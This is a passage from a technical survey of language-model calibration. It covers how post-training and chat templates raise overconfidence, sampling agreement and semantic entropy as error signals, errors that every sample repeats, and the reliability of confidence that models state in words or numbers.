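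Recent models still have trouble with "none of the above". In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models chose it only 11% of the time when it was correct, and chose the most famous name 34% of the time. Across the whole test, confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however famous the chosen name was, even though accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least famous choices to 0.03 for the most famous. Accuracy that low suggests that the test was designed so that the famous names were mostly wrong.

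Adding options to an open question can have the opposite effect. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on factual questions, first without options and then with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. It measured the confidence the models stated, so its results bear only indirectly on token probabilities. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, adding the options raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 0.35 to 0.73 and lowered ECE from 0.450 to 0.037.

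Most of GPT-4o's improvement with answer options came from higher accuracy, not from much greater caution. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.80 without options and at least 0.70 with them. The pattern is even clearer for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy rose from 0.06 to 0.45 while its ECE fell from 0.799 to 0.367. Those figures imply an average confidence of roughly 0.85 without options and 0.81 with them. On the easier TriviaQA, GPT-4o's ECE rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083. A good result on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on open questions about the same facts.

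### What post-training changes

Nakkiran and colleagues found that most of the miscalibrated post-trained models they tested were overconfident. To see which training stage was responsible, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, with the same loss as pretraining. DPO trains it to favour the better of two answers. The base and supervised versions were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was much worse.

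Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, explain this by the shape of the DPO loss. For one pair of answers it is

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is how far training has raised the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss always falls as $\Delta$ grows. Unlike the pretraining loss, it has no term that ties the model's probabilities to how often its answers are right.

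When Huang and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the data, ECE on factual questions rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last, and accuracy fell from 0.476 to 0.429. They then limited how far $\Delta$ could lower the loss, with a stricter limit where the starting model was uncertain. This preserved accuracy and reduced confident errors by up to 35%, but ECE still reached 0.363. After a single pass, the limit made almost no difference.

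Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, has a similar effect. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879 after supervised fine-tuning, against 0.135 and 0.809 after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models included Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning apparently reversed some of this effect.

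Supervised fine-tuning can make calibration worse. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares 216 combinations of model, data set and confidence measure, and finds that calibration can change considerably after one pass over the fine-tuning data. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 on TriviaQA after each stage of post-training and found that every stage, including the supervised one, made calibration worse. Given the theorem, a likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning rewards calibration on the fine-tuning examples, which may have little in common with trivia.

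Some of this damage may be easy to repair. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests with different kinds of question. They cautioned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature can't fix, and post-training has become far more intensive since then.

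*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the general problem to developers optimising accuracy and mostly not checking calibration. Training can therefore damage calibration without anyone noticing.

### The chat template and a model's own answers

Post-trained models normally receive text in a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of this template from that of post-training. They gave six models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, and used the probability of each of the four answer letters as the model's confidence in that answer. The table shows ECE.

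| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 0.131 to ECE and the template added another 0.027, so calibration worsened even though accuracy rose slightly at both steps. It worsened less in the larger model of each family. MMLU includes specialist subjects such as law and medicine, but these figures pool all 57 subjects, so they can't be used to tell whether calibration was worse in the less familiar ones.

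The template matters more when someone asks the model to judge an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. When the answer appeared as the model's own, average confidence was higher by 16 percentage points when measured as the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model wrote a percentage, and 27 points when it gave a phrase from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

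The experimenters supplied the "own" answers in the MMLU experiment, putting each of the four options, including the three wrong ones, in the assistant's part in turn. Confidence in the four should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Putting an answer in the assistant's part was therefore enough to raise the model's confidence in it. The effect also appeared, though it was mostly smaller, on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without options.

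This suggests the simple remedy of copying the model's answer into a user message before asking about it. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the experimenters measured confidence. It reduces one source of overconfidence, but telling a right answer from a wrong one still requires some knowledge of the subject.

### Measurements on rare facts

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six post-trained models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They used the average token probability of the answer as confidence, and measured the popularity of a person or place by counting the Wikipedia language editions that cover them. Average confidence in wrong answers was 0.765, and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.356.

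The wrong answers were not random. Between 40% and 70% of those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, depending on the subject, were more popular than the right answer. The pattern was clearest on the basketball questions, where models knew least. Only 13% of the wrong birthplaces GPT-3.5 Turbo gave were distinct, so it must have repeated the same well-known cities.

Models also tended to be more confident in a wrong answer when more Wikipedia articles mentioned it together with the subject of the question. For example, a model asked who directed a film could confidently name its producer. This pattern held for films and songs but mostly disappeared for basketball players, who rarely appear in the same article as their birthplace. Among Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the pattern was no weaker in the larger ones.

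These experiments did not include base models. Huang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers people and things of widely varying fame. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The last two columns show the number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained |
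|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points, whereas ECE rose by at least 0.24, so most of the rise in ECE must come from higher confidence. The confident errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month, which are obscure but not the most obscure in the set. This may be because the models had seen enough about these subjects to produce a plausible answer, but not enough to get it right.

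The rise in confident errors after post-training is too large to be in doubt, but it is uncertain how much comes from changes in the models' weights and how much from the chat template. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the confident errors to the weights and only a small part to the template. Yet removing the template eliminated 49% of the additional confident errors in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. The counts also vary between their experiments. Qwen3-8B made 924 confident errors with the template in this comparison, against 1,768 in the main one.

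If base models are better calibrated, they could score the answers of post-trained models. Tan and colleagues do this by feeding the question and the post-trained model's answer into the base model and averaging the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. The table compares the ECE of this score with the ECE of the post-trained model's own probabilities. Natural Questions and WebQuestions are two more sets of factual questions, and SQuAD consists of questions people wrote about Wikipedia passages.

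| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, own | Llama 3.1 8B, base score | OLMo 2 7B, own | OLMo 2 7B, base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| WebQuestions | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The base model's score was better in every case, but it was well calibrated only on TriviaQA and MMLU. An engineer who checked only those two would have been badly misled about the other three.

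These results don't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns the total probability of a meaning, not an average over tokens. Suppose that a model is unsure which name to give and assigns a probability of 0.2 to the first token of a wrong three-token name. After that token, the other two may be almost certain. The whole name then has a probability of about 0.2, but the average over its tokens is about 0.73. Huang and colleagues also note that most of the uncertainty lies in the first token. Such averages are common and easy to compute, but the training loss gives no reason to expect them to be calibrated, even in a base model.

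## Agreement among repeated answers

Averaging the probabilities of an answer's tokens can hide a model's uncertainty about the first token. Repeating the question reveals this uncertainty, because the model samples the first token again for each answer. Agreement among repeated answers is therefore often a better signal of error than token probability, and it needs no training examples that could come from the wrong domain. But generating several answers takes several times as much compute, and agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

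### From ten answers to one number

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. It answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The share of the most common answer, 0.6, is the sampling agreement, and it serves as the confidence in "Canberra".

The other common summary is entropy, which takes every group into account. If $p_k$ is the share of group $k$, the entropy is

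$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 nats if all ten differ. It can also differ between sets of answers in which the most common answer has the same share. If the four answers other than Canberra had named four different cities, agreement would still be 0.6, but entropy would be 1.23 nats. Entropy can be used to rank answers, but it has to be converted into a probability before it can be calibrated.

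Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If six of the ten agree, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The result also depends on the sampling temperature. If the three cities were single tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Agreement would rise without any change in the model. Published experiments use temperatures from 0.5 to 1, so their levels of agreement are not directly comparable.

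### Semantic entropy

Grouping answers by meaning is easy when they are numbers but harder when they are sentences. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a method called semantic entropy in 2023, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a larger scale. A second language model judges whether two answers imply each other, and if they do, they go into the same group. The standard version adds up the probabilities that the answering model gives to the answers in each group. A simpler version counts the answers instead, as in the Canberra example. It works about as well, and it suits commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

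Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. With ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over the exact wording reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.687. The classifier got worse when its training examples came from a different set of questions. Semantic entropy uses no training examples, so such a mismatch can't affect it.

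They also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. They turned 150 claims from the biographies into questions, asked GPT-4 each question three more times, and computed the entropy of the answers. The entropy picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The test is small, but it is one of the few on obscure people.

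The grouping step can go wrong. One model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so semantic entropy put the answers in separate groups and wrongly signalled an error. The method also takes a lot of computation. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it needs ten answers per question and that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

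Later methods each address one of these problems. Kernel Language Entropy replaces the separate groups with degrees of similarity, so two answers count as partly similar if only one implies the other, as with the two BSkyB dates (described in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). Semantic entropy probes estimate the entropy from the model's internal activations, without repeated answers (described in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, 2026). In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026) group answers by their distance in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together, with little loss of accuracy. None of these methods has replaced semantic entropy, which is still the usual baseline in 2026.

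### Errors that every sample repeats

Disagreement measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary. It would easily catch the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for one person. But if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, disagreement can't distinguish the error from knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only errors that vary between random samples, not, for example, misconceptions that a model has learned from its training data.

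*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for trained probes. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the model was almost as consistent when it was wrong as when it was right.

Models also repeat errors that are not popular myths. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each of many trivia and science questions and looked for cases in which all 15 were wrong and meant the same thing. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low figures are partly due to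 Tan and colleagues selecting these errors for having no spread. More worryingly, repeated errors make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that a model can repeat an error even when it has learned the right answer. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then put the same questions in a different setting. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project, and in the other, a student who only needs to pass a test answers a friend's questions. The models, which had 7 to 27 billion parameters, got some of the questions wrong in these settings.

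Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the first token, that token's lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. They also tested three filters meant to block uncertain answers, and the one based on the diversity of repeated answers let the most errors through. The confident errors overlapped between the two settings more than chance would predict.

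These errors show that ten samples from one prompt measure agreement only under that prompt. Asking the question in several settings would expose errors of this kind, because the model answered correctly in the original one. The errors appeared only after the prompt changed, so they don't show how often a model is confidently wrong in ordinary use.

### Stronger models and harder questions

Strong agreement can be especially misleading on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, including many to GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 had an average agreement of 0.89 on these questions, but its most common answer was right only 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had a lower agreement, 0.82, and was right 52% of the time. Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to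 a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Students collected these answers for a university course and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the test on 48 questions with a recorded version of GPT-4.1 and got the same agreement and accuracy. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4.1, but in a small check, Claude Opus 4.7 also had higher agreement (0.94) than accuracy (0.58). Pretraining tends to calibrate sampled answers, but Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

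Some of the agreement was unrelated to the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content for only 56% of the questions. Shuffling the options between samples should therefore expose some of the false agreement.

Models that reason before answering make fewer errors, but comparing their repeated answers is less likely to reveal the errors that remain. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters with and without reasoning, using the same weights for both. The paper measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical. If five answers are wrong and split 3 to 2, four of the ten possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.4. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13.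 It also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 0.37 to 0.14.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that when frontier models of 2025 got a question wrong on the American law school admission test, they typically gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts.

Agreement can still be the best signal available. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) tested recent Qwen and Gemma models on GPQA Diamond and compared agreement with uncertainty measured within a single answer. It scored each signal by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a signal finds most failures with few false alarms. Agreement scored about 0.78 and single-answer uncertainty about 0.42. Combining the two added another 0.03 to 0.05.

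A second model can catch some of the errors that a first model repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues also trained a probe on the second model's internal activations, and adding it improved detection of these errors in every comparison.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence on hard multiple-choice questions. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models on the 12 to 15 questions that both models got wrong. Each pair chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of these questions, against 27% to 38% expected by chance. This is consistent with the 9.6%, which also counts the questions that the second model answered correctly.

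### Moving between languages and sets of questions

Generating many answers to every question often takes too much computation. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) therefore predict agreement from a single answer. They first generate two answers to each of a few hundred questions and record only whether the two match, so they don't need to know which answers are right.

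One match or mismatch reveals little about a question, but the average over many similar questions is informative. Suppose that 100 answers have a score near 0.9, and that the second answer matches the first in 70 cases. The system then reports a confidence of 0.7 for any new answer with that score. Write $U$ for the score, $B$ for the match (1 or 0) and $S$ for the true chance of a match on a given question. The method works because

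$$\mathbb{E}[B\mid U]=\mathbb{E}[S\mid U]$$

The simpler variant uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the score. The other variant learns a score from the model's internal activations, again using only matches and mismatches. In both, a non-decreasing step function then converts the score into a confidence.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted the method on one group of languages in PolyMath, a set of mathematics problems in many languages, and tested it on another group. They also fitted and tested it on different datasets, moving between PolyMath and GSM8K and among three sets of factual questions (SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions), but not from mathematics to factual questions. The table shows ECE after each kind of move. The method in the last row needs no fitting.

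| Method | Between languages | Between mathematics sets | Between factual sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Matches, token-probability score | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Matches, learned score | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 sampled answers | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The variant with the learned score beat uncorrected token probabilities in all three settings, but only barely in mathematics. Without a shift, it had cut ECE in mathematics from 0.102 to 0.046, so moving between the two sets removed most of the benefit. On factual questions, most of the benefit remained. Even agreement with 100 answers had an ECE of 0.141 on those questions, so much of the remaining error probably comes from the difference between agreement and correctness, which better fitting could not remove.

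The variant built on token probabilities did worse in mathematics than no correction. Its ECE was 0.045 without a shift and 0.140 with one. The step function assumes that a given token probability always goes with the same level of agreement, but Zollo and colleagues suggest that this relation changes from one set to another. This is probably because the average covers every token of the reasoning, so it also depends on how the model writes out its steps. Althoubi found that even within one model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a high probability for the answer predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on.

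Scoring answers with the base model had worked on TriviaQA and MMLU, but it also failed on these reasoning models. When Zollo and colleagues tried it with five Qwen3 models, the base model's probabilities for the final answers did no better than guessing at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### Thinly covered languages

The questions in these tests come from well-known sets on common subjects. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing unfamiliar material by translating factual questions into languages that are scarce in training data. Llama 70B, for example, correctly named the capital of Irion County in Texas when asked in English or German, but not in Hindi or Bengali. The table gives averages over four Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The AUROC values are for semantic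 entropy.

| Question | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Urdu | AUROC, English | AUROC, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a region | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Country of a place | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Official language | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that error detection is fairly robust, because AUROC fell much less than accuracy. This comparison understates the decline in error detection, since guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. On questions about capitals, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.21 above guessing in English and 0.09 above it in Urdu, so it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. It lost about a quarter of that advantage on countries and none on official languages. On multiple-choice exam questions, it lost about half between English and Bengali.

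Some of the loss on capitals may come from marking errors. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. In a check of 50 answers per language, this rule was right for 90% of the English answers but only 80% of the Urdu ones. Many of the errors were correct answers marked wrong because they were spelled differently. The results also don't include a measure of calibration, so they don't show whether the models became more overconfident in Urdu or just gave more scattered answers.

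## Confidence that a model states in words or numbers

Asking a model how sure it is takes only a few extra tokens, whereas measuring agreement takes many answers to each question. Asking also works with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. But the model generates its stated confidence in the same way as the rest of its text, so nothing guarantees that it is accurate. Stated confidence is usually too high, and in a 2026 test it was much less well calibrated on local facts with little coverage than on ordinary trivia.

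### How to ask for a number or a phrase

A model can give its answer and its confidence in a single reply. An experimenter can also show the model the question and its answer in a second prompt, and ask how likely the answer is to be right. A third method is to ask for confidence before the model answers. This takes little compute, and a system can use the stated confidence to decide whether to look something up or pass the question to a stronger model.

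*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning, which is about whether it can solve the question, from its confidence after reasoning, which is about whether the answer it gave is right. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction.

Some prompts ask for a phrase instead of a number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers the model ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) converted phrases into probabilities using either a survey of what 123 people took each phrase to mean or the model's accuracy when it used the phrase on a set of marked questions.

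The confidence a model states can depend heavily on the form of its answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number, with 5 meaning certain. But Tian and colleagues found that numbers did as well as words or better, so neither form is always preferable.

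### Where the number comes from

A model's training data includes many statements by people about how sure they are, and the numbers the model states resemble theirs. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidences were mostly between 80% and 100% and tended to be multiples of 5.

According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model forms a representation of its confidence while it writes the answer, before anyone asks for a rating, and retrieves it later. This representation explains much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't, so stated confidence is probably not just imitation.

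But stated confidence seems to depend only weakly on whether the answer is right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces the stated number to internal components that respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Kim and Kang tested this by giving answers to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and having them write only the probability that each answer was correct. On average, the models gave a correct answer a probability just 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave the wrong answer a higher probability in 22% of pairs and gave both answers the same probability in 46%.

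If ties count as half, the correct answer won 55% of these comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same models rated their own answers to different questions, their average AUROC was 0.702. The difference is probably because stated confidence mostly reflects how hard a question looks, which helps separate easy questions from hard ones. An unfamiliar question that looks easy would therefore get a high confidence rating.

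The wording of an answer also affects how much confidence a model states in it. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings of the answer, models stated 0.114 more confidence in the standard spelling than in an accepted alternative. On questions they had got wrong, models stated 0.044 more confidence in their own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer, although the prompt did not say where either answer came from.

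Current commercial models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

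On a more unusual task, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence was no use in predicting whether the model was right. Average confidence differed reliably and by a lot between models, so a high number on this task depended more on which model gave it than on whether the answer was right.

### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

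Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were the first to show that a language model could learn to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence label, which was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 30% of one type of subtraction question right, every answer of that type was labeled 30%, whether or not it was correct.

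They then tested the model on two other sets of arithmetic questions, one with several right answers per question, such as naming a prime number below 208, and one with multiplication and division questions that have a single right answer. The table compares stated confidence with the probability of the answer's tokens, a fine-tuned probability that the answer is "true", and the constant that scored best on the training questions. ECE here uses groups with equal numbers of answers.

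| Confidence | Several answers, Brier | Several answers, ECE | Multiply and divide, Brier | Multiply and divide, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "true", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence was clearly best on the questions with several answers. These were easier for GPT-3 than the training questions, with a median accuracy across question types of 65%, against 21% in training. The model raised its confidence on them, but not enough, so it was underconfident. On multiplication and division, which were harder than the training questions, stated confidence had no better a Brier score than the constant and more than twice its ECE. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model stays moderately calibrated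 under a substantial shift, but only one of the two test sets supports this well.

The underconfidence is consistent with how classifiers behave. If confidence changes less than accuracy does, it will be too low on easier questions and too high on harder ones. Unfamiliar questions are usually harder, which is why studies of them mostly find overconfidence.

Researchers have since trained stated confidence by reinforcement learning, as in *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), but most users simply prompt for it.

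### The disagreement over prompted numbers

Two papers from 2023 reached different conclusions about prompting. Tian and colleagues tested five chat models, including GPT-4, and found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than agreement among ten sampled answers. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, and keeping the most probable one helped further. The table shows GPT-4's ECE, which Tian and colleagues may have computed from squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, so these figures are best compared only with each other.

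| Questions | Agreement of ten answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Xiong and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion after testing five models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, professional law and business ethics. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.180, but its average AUROC was only 0.627. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence in every answer. It was right 93.6% of the time, so its ECE was 0.064, but its constant confidence couldn't be used to identify the wrong answers.

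The papers used different questions and emphasised different measures. Xiong and colleagues compared several methods for GPT-3.5 on five of their tasks. Asking for several guesses gave an ECE of 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 from agreement among five answers. This fits Tian and colleagues' result. But agreement had an AUROC of 0.730, against 0.652 for the stated numbers. So prompting could bring the level of confidence roughly into line with accuracy, but agreement was better for finding errors.

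Kim and Kang show that comparisons between stated confidence and token probability also depend on how the experimenter measures token probability. They kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and computed that answer's token probability after two different texts. Each figure is an average over 20 combinations of model and question set.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
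| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than token probability when token probability is measured after the bare question, but worse when it is measured after the original prompt. The changes in expected calibration error (ECE) are even larger, but they are not visible in the averages because their direction varied. In a typical combination, the choice between the bare question and the original prompt changed the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probability by 0.287. Token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and always too high after the original prompt.

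As a result, the better way to compute token probability depends on how hard the questions are. The original prompt gave the better-calibrated token probabilities in 8 of the 10 combinations where accuracy was above 0.5, and in none where it was below 0.5. A researcher who moves from an easy subject to a hard one could therefore see one signal become better calibrated than another even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Kim and Kang recommend reporting the full prompt and giving AUROC alongside ECE. Their main experiments cover small open models that answer briefly in English without reasoning first, though the effect also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

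### Whether "fairly certain" keeps its meaning

A phrase like "fairly certain" can be informative even if a model uses it differently from people. If the model is right 65% of the time when it writes the phrase, a reader who knows this can treat it as a confidence of 0.65. This works on a new subject only if the model is right about as often when it uses the phrase there.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models and seven sets of questions, including school mathematics, medical exams and legal cases. For each model and set, they measured how often answers containing a given phrase expressing confidence were right. For example, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set of yes-or-no questions, and 20 were correct, which gave the phrase a value of 0.645. They then used these values as the model's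 confidence on new questions from the same set and from the other sets.

| Model | Phrases, same set | Phrases, other sets | Stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.086 | 0.118 | 0.076 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.079 | 0.236 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.101 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| Average of all seven models | 0.082 | 0.177 | 0.166 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) more than doubled on average when the phrase values came from a different set. The phrases had an advantage over the numbers, because Liu and colleagues had fitted the phrase values to marked answers but left the numbers uncorrected. Even so, six of the seven models did slightly better with uncorrected numbers than with phrase values from another subject.

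The accuracy of answers given with a particular confidence phrase mostly followed the model's accuracy on the whole question set, with an average correlation of 0.76. Answers marked "fairly certain" therefore tend to be correct less often on a hard subject than on an easy one. Classifiers calibrated with temperature scaling have the same problem.

The order of the phrases by accuracy also varied between question sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. For example, "quite sure" might indicate a better answer than "likely" in one subject but not in another. Some of this variation could be noise, because Liu and colleagues included phrases that a model had used as few as ten times, but the correlation was still 0.21 when they required at least 100 uses. Both the values and the order were more stable for more accurate models, though this pattern is based on only seven models.

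The confidence numbers that models state also separate right from wrong answers better in some subjects than in others. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compared 33 frontier models on MMLU and found this separation strongest on applied professional knowledge and weakest on formal reasoning and natural science. The pattern was reliable for the models as a group, but not for individual models.

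### English, translated Marathi and local Marathi questions

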